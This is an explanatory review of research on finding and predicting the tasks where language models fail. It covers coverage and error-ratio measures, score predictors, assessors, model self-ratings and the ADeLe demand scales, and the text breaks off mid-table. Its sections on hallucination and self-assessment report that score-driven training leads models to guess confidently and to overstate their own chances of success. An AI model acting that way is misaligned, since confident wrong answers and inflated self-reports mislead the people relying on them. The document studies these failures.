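# Finding the tasks where language models fail before they are deployed

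## What a weak task area is and how one is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, should come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining). They then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which produces an instruction-following model that will summarize a contract, translate a letter or plan a week of meals when asked.

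Ordinary software has menus that show what it can do, but an instruction-following model has only a blank text box. It gives a fluent answer to nearly any request, including requests it can't carry out. The research described below tries to find those requests automatically, before people depend on the answers.

For now, users do much of that work. Nadkarni, Wang and Smith (2024), in *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction*, pointed out that developers' documentation breaks performance down by broad category or by benchmark (a standard set of test questions). For anything finer, the best a user can do is try a prompt and check the output. Different users therefore repeat, and pay for, the same trials. The paper mentions only in a footnote that users may not realize they need to check at all, and may trust any confident answer. *Overreliance* is using a model's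 answer where the model is likely to be wrong.

### Why a model answers anyway

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Tuning a model for benchmark scores therefore tends to produce a model that guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

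Besides grading, pretraining also causes errors, even when the training text contains none. For example, birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Asking the model beforehand how likely it is to succeed also doesn't help much. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked this of a large model, GLM-5.2, and a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, before each attempted a set of command-line tasks. On one task, both models estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

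### The terms, with one example

The *target model* is the model whose failures a researcher wants to find. It might write good essays but make mistakes when adding fractions with different denominators. The question "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" and its expected answer, 5/6, form an *instance*. If the model answers 2/5, that instance is a *failure case*. All the instances that share the instruction "add these two fractions" make up a *task*.

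Sums of fractions with different denominators form a *weak area* if the model fails on them much more often than elsewhere and someone can describe the group in words. The sentence describing the group is a *failure description*. A weak area doesn't have to match a task. This one covers only part of fraction addition, since the model adds 1/5 and 2/5 without trouble.

The model got 2/5 by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. If the same mistake appears across many related failure cases, it is a *failure mode*, which *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines by how the model fails and not merely by what the input is about. The same area can contain other modes, such as finding the common denominator but forgetting to adjust the top numbers, which gives 2/6. A mode can also occur in more than one area. Adding the tops and bottoms could equally lead to a wrong answer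 in a recipe or a probability question that wouldn't be classified under fractions.

The example is only illustrative, because current models rarely get plain sums wrong. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that 23 models averaged 100% on addition but did poorly on visual search tasks such as counting zeros. Some of the starkest gaps are now in tasks that involve pictures. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 visual problems (10.6%), while three human participants averaged 96.1%.

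### Predicting, discovering and explaining

A teacher with a fractions worksheet wants a prediction of what share of the questions the model will get right. The teacher has already named the task, and the output is a number. A developer who has never thought about fractions needs discovery, which starts without a named task and produces a description of a failure. An engineer who wants to repair the failure needs an explanation of its cause. For example, the training text may have held few worked examples, or the model may mishandle the slash in 1/2.

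A researcher can check a prediction against the target model's actual score. To check a discovery, the researcher has to collect new questions that fit the description and see whether the model fails on those too. To check an explanation, the researcher has to change the supposed cause and see whether the errors change. For example, if the slash in fractions causes the errors, writing the fractions out in words should remove most of them.

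Success at one job is little evidence of success at the others. A prediction method might do well only because models tend to do badly with worksheets full of symbols, which is useful to the teacher but gives the engineer almost no information. A low score can also have several causes at once. On another task in Suvarna and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but rated 31 as successes. It had trouble solving the task and separate trouble recognizing a solution, and the 3% success rate doesn't distinguish the two.

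### Coverage and error ratio

Once a researcher has a candidate group of instances, two numbers help to decide whether it deserves a warning. Both come from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, a study of how to teach users where models fail. For a group G,

coverage(G) = wrong answers inside G ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio(G) = wrong answers inside G ÷ right answers inside G

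(One sentence in the paper swaps the symbols for right and wrong answers, but its prose definitions fit this reading.)

Suppose the target model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Sixty of the questions ask for sums of fractions with different denominators, and the model gets 30 of those wrong and 30 right. Coverage is 30/200, or 15%. The error ratio is 30/30, or 1. The table lists that group with others that a search might propose.

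| Group | Questions | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Problems that take several steps | 700 | 160 | 80% | 0.30 | 23% |
| Sums of fractions with different denominators | 60 | 30 | 15% | 1 | 50% |
| Sums of sevenths and ninths | 4 | 4 | 2% | undefined | 100% |

A group of problems can have high coverage and still be useless as a warning. "Problems that take several steps" covers four-fifths of the errors, but the model gets 23% of those problems wrong against 20% overall, so a user who heeded the warning would lose 540 right answers to avoid 160 wrong ones. The group of all questions has perfect coverage, but a warning about it would amount to advice not to use the model.

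The bottom row has the opposite fault. Its warning would be accurate, as far as four questions can show, but it would spare users only 2% of the errors. Its error ratio also can't be calculated, because the denominator is zero. Stringham and colleagues found a similar case, a school-math topic with 0% accuracy, and left it out so that it wouldn't skew their analysis.

An error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, so it is higher than the error rate. A ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, which is an error rate of one in three. In general, a ratio of r corresponds to an error rate of r/(1 + r), so a ratio of 0.33 is a rate of about one in four. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 in their tests, but noted that 0.33 might justify a warning in medical diagnosis. They also suggest low cutoffs for models that are highly accurate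 overall, because their rare failures would otherwise never reach the cutoff.

Neither number shows whether a group is large enough to trust. Three wrong answers out of six give an error ratio of 1, the same as 30 out of 60. But if a model gets 20% of everything wrong and has no weak areas, about one in ten random groups of six answers will still contain three or more errors by chance, so a search through hundreds of small groups will find many of them. A random group of 60 would almost never contain 30 errors.

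### How good is a prediction?

A *predictor* is a separate model or rule that estimates the target model's success without seeing its answer. Some predictors give one score for a whole task, while others, called *assessors*, give a probability of success for each instance. These two kinds of output need different measures.

The usual measures for predicted task scores are MAE (mean absolute error) and RMSE (root mean squared error). If the target model's true scores on three tasks are 90, 60 and 30 out of 100, and a predictor gives 80, 60 and 50, it misses by 10, 0 and 20 points. The MAE is the average miss, 10 points. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared miss, √(500/3), or about 12.9 points. Squaring makes large misses count for more. Whether 12.9 is good depends on how much the scores vary, so Nadkarni and colleagues compare their predictors with a rule that ignores the task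 and always guesses the average score. A predictor that can't beat this rule isn't useful for identifying hard tasks. In this example the rule guesses 60 every time and has an RMSE of 24.5.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures an assessor's ranking as the chance that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. For example, if the assessor gave 0.9 and 0.6 to two questions the target model got right, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two it got wrong, there are four pairs of a success and a failure. The assessor ordered three of them correctly and one incorrectly (0.6 against 0.7), so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

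*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual outcomes. If an assessor gives the target model an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and the model gets 80 right, the assessor is well calibrated on those questions. If the model gets only 60 right, the assessor is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

An assessor can be well calibrated without ranking questions well, or the reverse. If it gives every question the model's average success rate, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores don't show which questions to avoid. Halving every probability from a good assessor leaves the ranking unchanged but ruins the calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, yet most ranked tasks better than chance.

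Overconfidence varies a good deal between models. Across two sets of command-line tasks, Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. They also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier set, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The small models would have done better by answering "50%" every time, which scores 0.25.

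### What an average score hides

In the worked example, the target model scores 80%. It would score 77% if it had failed all 60 fraction questions, and 83% if it had answered them all correctly. A buyer comparing models only by overall score could hardly tell whether a model was very bad or very good at fractions.

Real benchmarks behave similarly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%. For pairs of models with similar totals, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a median difference of 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points when averaged subject by subject. Some of the larger difference is probably noise, since each subject has fewer questions than the whole benchmark. The spread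 can be much wider in actual use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for its coding agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. Between August and mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models.

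Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged if it is expert on many hard tasks but cannot do some that most people find simple. An average score can also hide a model's unreliability on a single question. Faghih, Cheng and Saha (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, put each request to models in five equivalent wordings. For about half of the model pairs with nearly equal averages, which model was better depended on whether a model had to succeed on just one of the five wordings or on all of them.

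The best recent evidence that errors cluster comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary questions in 136 families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a model had to get all 16 attempts at a family right, four per variant, the average fell to 85.8%. That drop shows a real reliability problem, but it would have been much larger if errors fell at random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get through only about 61% of families. The failures were concentrated, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. These figures don't give a failure rate for everyday use, because the test kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong.

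Researchers use several kinds of evidence to find weak task areas. Predicting failures from a task's wording takes little compute, but the predictions may be unreliable *out of distribution*, on tasks unlike those in the predictor's training. Recorded errors show what the target model did, though only on questions somebody thought to ask. Generated tests add new questions, written by one language model for another. Often a *judge model*, also a language model, decides whether the answers are correct, so mistakes by the writer or the judge can be mistaken for failures of the target. Observed use shows what people ask, but usually comes without an answer key. Experiments with people test whether those who have read a description of a model's failures stop relying on it where it is weak.

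## Predicting a model's score on a task from its written description

Anyone about to give a language model a new kind of task has at least the written instruction. If its wording were enough to forecast the model's score, they could be warned of a likely failure without running the model or preparing an answer key. Nadkarni and colleagues tried to forecast scores this way in 2024 and concluded that it was very hard. Later attempts with fuller descriptions and stronger predictors have been more accurate, but their errors are still large.

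### A second model that reads only the instruction

First, the target model attempts many tasks that were not part of its training, and an automatic measure scores its answers to each task from 0 to 100. The researchers use these scores to train a second model to predict the score for a task from its written instruction. They then test this predictor on instructions it hasn't seen and measure how far its predictions are from the target model's actual scores.

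The tasks came from the test portion of Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection in which each task has a written instruction and a set of instances. Nadkarni and colleagues randomly split these tasks ten times, each time using 80% to train the predictor, 10% to tune its settings and 10% (only 12 tasks) for the final test.

Three of the five main targets, Alpaca, Vicuna and Tülu, are versions of Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predictors include RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which are small and take little compute to run. They also include LLaMA-13B, which has about 36 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. It takes about as much compute to run as many of the targets, so the researchers included it mainly to see how well a large predictor could do. Every predictor had to beat the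 average guess, which here is the mean score of the training tasks.

The researchers scored the targets' answers with exact match and ROUGE-L. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to the expected one. ROUGE-L gives partial credit for words that appear in both answers in the same order. If the expected answer is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat is on the mat", exact match gives 0 and ROUGE-L gives about 83, because five of the six words match in order. The table shows the RMSE of the predictions in points, averaged over the ten splits.

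| Target model | Exact match: average guess | Exact match: RoBERTa-large | Exact match: LLaMA-13B | ROUGE-L: average guess | ROUGE-L: RoBERTa-large | ROUGE-L: LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 25.7 | 27.4 | 19.1 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 22.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.4 | 26.9 | 18.9 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Tülu-13B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 | 33.0 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 21.6 |
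| GPT-4 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa-large did slightly worse than guessing the average score in every case, and RoBERTa-base did about as badly. Plots of RoBERTa-large's predictions show that it gave roughly the same score to every task in a split, so it had learned almost nothing from the instructions.

LLaMA-13B predicted exact match much better. For GPT-4, the RMSE fell from 36.4 to 22.4, a reduction of roughly 60% in squared error. For the other four targets, the reduction was between 45% and 56%. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion, made about the RoBERTa results, that there may be little in the instructions to learn. They were right, though, that the predictions have limited practical value, because with a typical error of 22 points, a forecast of 60 doesn't distinguish a mediocre model from a good one.

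The size of the gain is also uncertain, because 12 tasks is a very small test set. A predictor that misses all twelve by 20 points has an RMSE of 20, but if it misses one of them by 80 instead, its RMSE rises to 30. LLaMA-13B's RMSE for GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 8.7 points across splits. All ten splits draw on the same 120 or so tasks, so they provide less evidence than ten separate experiments would. Still, the gain appeared for all five targets, and I would be surprised if it were pure luck.

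### Competence or answer format?

A task's instruction shows what kind of answer is needed, and that alone can predict much of the score when answers are graded by exact match. A competent model often produces the expected string when the answer is "yes" or "no". But even an excellent summary will almost never match the expected one word for word, so models score close to zero on summarization tasks regardless of their ability.

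A made-up example shows how much a predictor could gain from the answer format alone. Suppose half the tasks ask for a one-word label, and the target averages 70 on them with a standard deviation of 30. The other half ask for free text, and the target averages 10 with a standard deviation of 10. Guessing the overall average of 40 every time gives an RMSE of 37.4. A predictor that recognizes only the answer format, and guesses 70 or 10 accordingly, gets 22.4. Those figures are very close to the real ones for GPT-4, yet this predictor cannot identify which label tasks the target does badly on.

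The ROUGE-L results support the same conclusion. ROUGE-L gives free text partial credit, so the answer format should matter less, and LLaMA-13B's advantage nearly disappears under this measure. For GPT-4, its squared error was about 17% lower than that of always guessing the average score. The reduction was 7% for GPT-3.5, and the error was slightly higher than the baseline's for the other three targets. The two measures largely agree on one-word answers, so LLaMA-13B should have kept more of its advantage under ROUGE-L if it had learned which label tasks a target fails.

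This is not conclusive. ROUGE-L is a crude measure of quality and may hide real differences in competence, and it's odd that RoBERTa didn't pick up something as simple as answer format. A baseline that used only the format of each answer would help settle this, but Nadkarni and colleagues did not include one. The difference matters to users because a low predicted score that only reflects the need for long answers is no reason to avoid the model.

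### Changes that did not help

The researchers then tried several ways to make the targets more predictable:

- **Larger targets.** They compared versions of LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters. RoBERTa-large's RMSE on exact match rose from 20.7 to 31.7, but the average guess also got worse, from 21.3 to 30.0. The larger models' scores probably just covered a wider range.
- **More training tasks.** They added 156 tasks from BIG-bench, another large collection, and wrote instructions for those that had none. This made the training set nearly 2.5 times as large, but no RMSE changed by more than 2 points. Many of the added tasks, such as choosing chess moves or decoding encrypted text, were unlike those in the test.
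- **Demonstrations.** Adding two solved examples to each instruction raised the targets' own scores by roughly 2 to 6 points, but made them no easier to predict.
- **Loss instead of a score.** Loss measures how improbable the target model finds the expected answer, so it doesn't depend on matching the words of two texts. RoBERTa-large beat the average guess for two of the three open models and lost for the third, by margins smaller than the variation between splits.

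All of these tests used RoBERTa-large, which had learned almost nothing in the main experiment. Because it gives every task the same score, its results can't show much about whether extra instructions would help a predictor whose scores depend on the instructions. Adding the BIG-bench tasks to LLaMA-13B's training would have been more informative.

Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their data. Even with BIG-bench, they had only around 250 training instructions, because few such collections exist that current models haven't already trained on. Automatic measures also work poorly for creative or open-ended tasks, since two good answers may share few words. The experiments used only one wording for each task. Rewording an instruction can change a model's performance, so the predicted score may not tell users how well the model does the task in general, which is usually what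 they want to know.

### Fuller descriptions and a stronger predictor

Because training tasks are scarce, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, prompted existing language models to forecast scores without training them to do so. They first assembled EvalCast, a set of 2,290 task descriptions with GPT-4 or GPT-4o scores, drawn from 1,519 research papers.

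The descriptions are far more detailed than a user's instruction. Each one covers the format of the input and output, the source of the data, how the researchers graded the answers, what might make the task difficult and how they prompted the model. GPT-4 scored 15.9 on a task that involved turning how-to guides into a formal planning language. The description of that task mentions that the guides can run to several paragraphs and that the language is rarely used.

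The table gives the MAE in points. The average guess has a small unfair advantage here because it uses the average of the same scores the predictors have to forecast.

| Predictor | Scores from 2023–2024 | Scores from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5 cut the average error by about a third. Looking up the most similar descriptions and using their scores barely beat the average guess, so tasks with similar descriptions can still differ a lot in difficulty. These figures aren't directly comparable with the RMSEs above because the measure, tasks and targets differ.

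Park and colleagues also gave 140 descriptions to seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning, 20 each. The students' MAE was 19.6, compared with 21.7 for the average guess. GPT-5 did better than the students, but they had two or three minutes per forecast and couldn't look anything up, so the result is weak evidence of what experts could achieve with more time.

The student test is relevant to the question of answer format because it used only accuracy scores. Across the full set, a predictor can do better just by knowing that one measure usually gives lower scores than another. GPT-5 still beat the average guess on the student test, so it must have used something else as well.

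The chance of guessing correctly may explain part of that. The researchers took 50 descriptions of multiple-choice or classification tasks and changed only the number of possible answers, from 2 up to 20. The forecasts fell by an average of 15.6 points. A drop makes sense, but nobody checked its size by running the target model on the altered tasks. Among the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, the researchers attributed 34% to forecasts that stayed too close to the chance level and another 32% to underestimating how errors build up over several steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step problem correctly only about 35% of the time.

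### Ranking tasks is easier than scoring them

A forecast can get the scores on two tasks wrong and still rank the tasks correctly. Park and colleagues tested this on pairs of subsets from the same dataset, matched on paper, target model, metric and prompting style. GPT-5 picked the harder subset far more often than chance, and more often still when the true scores were far apart. Its mean absolute error was only 4 or 5 points lower than Qwen3-32B's, but the share of pairs it ranked correctly was nearly 20 percentage points higher.

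One example comes from a radio show with two kinds of word puzzle. Callers solve one kind live in a few seconds, and listeners get a week to solve the other. GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would score 68% on the live puzzles and 14% on the weekly ones. The actual scores were about 65% and 6%. The forecast is impressive, but the descriptions contained strong clues about difficulty. The live puzzles were described as easier than the weekly ones, and the description of the weekly puzzles mentioned that listeners might think about them for days.

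A ranking like this can help someone choose which of several tests to build first. It is less useful to someone with one task and one model who needs to know whether the score will be acceptable.

More recent models show a similar pattern on a related problem. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much a proposed change to a machine-learning program would alter its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of 269 ideas, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. It also underestimated large effects, predicting about 1.2 units of change where the true change was 2. The models were shown the current code, its score and the exact edit, which is much more information than a task description provides.

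### Could GPT-5 have known the scores already?

Some of the papers in EvalCast might have been in GPT-5's training data, in which case it would be recalling scores rather than forecasting them. Park and colleagues removed dataset names and results from the descriptions. People who checked a sample of 60 descriptions found one that still identified its dataset and none that contained the score. The 2025 scores come from papers published after GPT-5's training data ends, and its error on them was almost the same as on the older scores.

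A model that can search the web could also look up the answer instead of predicting it. With GPT-5's built-in search, about 70% of the source papers could be identified, so the researchers switched to their own search tool and blocked those papers. With this tool, GPT-5's MAE on the 2023–2024 scores fell only from 14.7 to 14.0, and Qwen3-32B's rose.

The strongest check used 79 new scores from 52 papers that had just appeared. The researchers collected the scores between September 5 and 23, 2025, and made their forecasts before outside search engines had indexed the papers. Without search, GPT-5 had an MAE of 15.0, compared with 25.5 for the average guess. Memory is very unlikely to explain this result.

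The descriptions may still leak information about the scores. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote them from the finished papers, and the researchers showed it the score so that it would describe the right experiment. After seeing GPT-4's low score, it could have made a task sound harder without mentioning a number. The check for leaked scores wouldn't necessarily catch that, and the September test used the same procedure. Descriptions that people wrote before running any experiment would rule it out. They would also be closer to what a user has, since a finished paper often explains in hindsight why its task was difficult.

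The choice of targets also limits the result. By 2025 much had been published about what GPT-4 and GPT-4o could do, so a predictor trained on that material can estimate their general level without using the task description, which it couldn't do for a newly released model with no published record.

### Asking the target model to rate itself

The target model may not be the best judge of its own abilities. In the command-line tests by Suvarna and colleagues, every model lowered its estimate of its own success when the tasks got harder, but by less than its real success rate fell.

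In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with several alternatives. One of their nine evaluations measured capability, or how well each model did on different subjects. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the true scores, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the target's true capability scores |
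|---|---|
| The target rates itself from a description | 0.06 |
| The target sees the description and picks between two situations | 0.29 |
| The target rates itself after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The target sees the exact questions and rates "capable AI agents in general" | 0.40 |
| The average of other models' measured scores | 0.83 |

Self-ratings were nearly useless when a model was given only a description. They were considerably better when it was shown the questions, but it did about as well when asked about AI agents in general, so the self-ratings don't seem to have reflected much information specific to that model. Models also did better at comparing two situations than at giving a rating, much as GPT-5 was better at ranking subsets than at scoring them.

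The last row shows that the scores were far from random. Models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and other models' results predicted a target model's profile well. But the models could not work out that profile from the descriptions.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found self-rating unreliable on a different kind of task. They gave models rows from tables, such as a patient's medical details, and asked for the probability of an outcome such as diabetes. Beforehand, each model read a description of the task and rated its own skill, either by predicting its AUROC or by giving a score from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1. AUROC here measures how well the model's probabilities rank people with the outcome above people without it.

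The smaller models' self-ratings had no relationship with their performance. Those of GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models tested, were somewhat more predictive. A much better predictor was how widely a model's probabilities varied across rows when it was run without an answer key. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC across 31 datasets, and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that can't do a task often gives nearly the same probability for every row. The method requires running the model, and it fails on tasks where the probabilities vary widely but are still wrong. However, it doesn't need correct answers, which are usually expensive to obtain.

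### Forecasts from a model's name and record

Newer predictors get much of their accuracy from information about the system and benchmark in question. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate what share of a benchmark's questions a given AI system would answer correctly. They gave Claude the system's name, a few facts such as its release date, and up to eight sample questions. On 400 system-benchmark pairs that they hadn't used in development, Claude's estimates had a root-mean-square error of 13 percentage points, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%.

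Shan and colleagues then hid the system's name, developer and release date in a smaller set of 71 cases. The RMSE rose from 14.1 to 21.1, hardly better than the 21.7 from guessing 50% every time, so the sample questions alone were of little use for predicting a score. This is consistent with EvalCast, where the target was always GPT-4 or GPT-4o and GPT-5 was told which. The systems in Shan and colleagues' data varied a great deal, and a question that is easy for one system may be impossible for another.

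Knowledge of names also goes out of date, so this kind of forecast is weakest for new models, which are the ones people most need forecasts for. Claude's training data ended in June 2026. On eight benchmarks released after that, it ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than a rule that favours the newer system, a difference that could be chance. In a pilot with 13 cases involving systems released from June onward, its RMSE was 30 points, against 32 for guessing 50% every time.

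Measured scores are a firmer basis for prediction than written descriptions. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and predicted missing scores from the rest. Half of the predictions fell within 4.6 points of the true score. Two numbers per model, one of them close to general ability, explained most of the differences between models. But the method works only if other models have already been run on the benchmark, so it can't help with a task that nobody has tested. It also predicts only a model's overall score on a benchmark, which can hide a weak area. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running the benchmark can still show where a model fails.

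Some predictors combine descriptions with a partial record of published results. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) is a benchmark for systems that forecast models' scores in different languages. It withholds some of the published papers, and the system has to use the rest to estimate the missing results for a given task, language and model family.

### How much an instruction can contain

A user could type "Solve this word puzzle" for either sort of radio puzzle, but GPT-4o scores about 65% on one sort and 6% on the other. The best single forecast for that instruction is about 35%, which is wrong by roughly 30 points in both cases. The error comes from not knowing which sort of puzzle the user has, so a better predictor wouldn't reduce it.

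A task's subject doesn't reliably predict a model's score either. Ren and colleagues created extra tasks by hiding a different column of each table and asking the models to predict it from the others, which brought the total to 316. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in AUROC was between tasks on the same dataset, and only 19% was between datasets. Many datasets had some tasks above 0.9 and others below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A warning such as "this model is weak on health data" would therefore be wrong about many individual tasks.

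Some columns are hard for any method to predict. When the researchers divided each AUROC by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the correct answers, the share of variation that lay between datasets rose to 53%. So language models seem to be better in some subjects than others, relative to what is possible. But a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the absolute AUROC, which depends heavily on the exact task.

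The score also depends on which model is tested, sometimes in ways that a task description can't reveal. In predicting whether house values in California exceeded $200,000, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.89 and GPT-4o-mini had 0.49, given the same table and wording. On a task about grading brain tumours, GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.88 and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.35.

A task's instruction often shows the answer format, and it may show that the task needs many steps or allows only a few possible answers. That can be enough to tell two very different tasks apart, but usually not to predict a score closely. Adding the missing details about the questions, the grading and the target soon takes about as much effort as running a small test.

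Shan and colleagues worked out how many graded answers would give an estimate as accurate as Claude's forecast. They estimated the success rate from k right answers out of n as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Matching the forecast took eight answers on the 400 new cases and four on 277 earlier ones, with an uncertainty range from zero to ten for the earlier cases. Anyone who can write and grade eight typical questions can therefore predict the score about as well as one of the best current models can when given the target model's name.

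The two can also work together. Their predictor treats the forecast as if it were four graded answers, after moving it a quarter of the way towards 50% to allow for overconfidence:

estimate = (right answers + 4 × adjusted forecast) ÷ (graded answers + 4)

If Claude forecasts 80%, the adjusted forecast is 72.5%. If the target then gets only one of its first four questions right, the estimate falls to (1 + 2.9)/8, or about 49%. In simulations, the starting forecast made almost no difference after about seven graded answers.

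## Predicting success on individual questions and agent runs

Eight graded answers may show that a model gets about half of a task right, but not which half. An assessor predicts whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. Researchers train it much as Nadkarni and colleagues trained their predictors, but on the target model's right and wrong answers to thousands of single questions instead of its scores for whole tasks.

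An assessor that predicts success from a question's wording may learn rules that hold only in its training data. If the chemistry tests in that data were hard, it may associate the word "molecule" with failure and underestimate how well a model will do on an easy chemistry quiz.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by rating every question on the same general scales, whatever its subject. They call their collection of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

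### Rating what a question demands

The method starts with 18 rubrics, each a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5+ with three sample questions for every level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online) and volume (how long a competent person would need). A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, which is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

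In a psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle that starts "if all A are B and some B are C" might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding other minds.

Zhou and colleagues want level 4 in chemistry to be about as hard as level 4 in logic, so they tie the levels to the share of people who could succeed. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10 can solve a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. They leave checking these proportions against real people to future work.

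GPT-4o rated all 16,108 questions in the battery on the 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Doing this by hand would take at least 2,900 hours, since people needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o seems to apply the rubrics much as their designers do, though outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently.

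The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 and removed those that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked. They also dropped about 12% of the rest because two judge models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. This makes the results more reliable but limits them to questions with clear answers, which many everyday requests don't have.

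### From results to ability levels

Fifteen target models then answered the questions. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, got 84%. The researchers used these results to estimate each model's ability on each scale.

For knowledge of natural sciences, for example, they sort the questions by their level on that scale. They leave out any question with a higher rating on another scale, because that other demand might have caused a failure. They then calculate the share of right answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The target's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%, so an ability of 4 means the target gets about half of the level 4 questions right.

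The researchers estimated Llama-3.1-405B's ability on this scale at 4.3, based on 3,785 questions, of which it got 62% right. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because the share it gets right at each level wouldn't change. This makes ability levels easier to compare across tests than average scores. Abilities above 5 are less certain because the scales end at 5+. They are extrapolations that depend partly on an assumption that success falls to zero by level 20.

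A simple example comes from the March 2025 preprint of the same work, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). It uses only four scales:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
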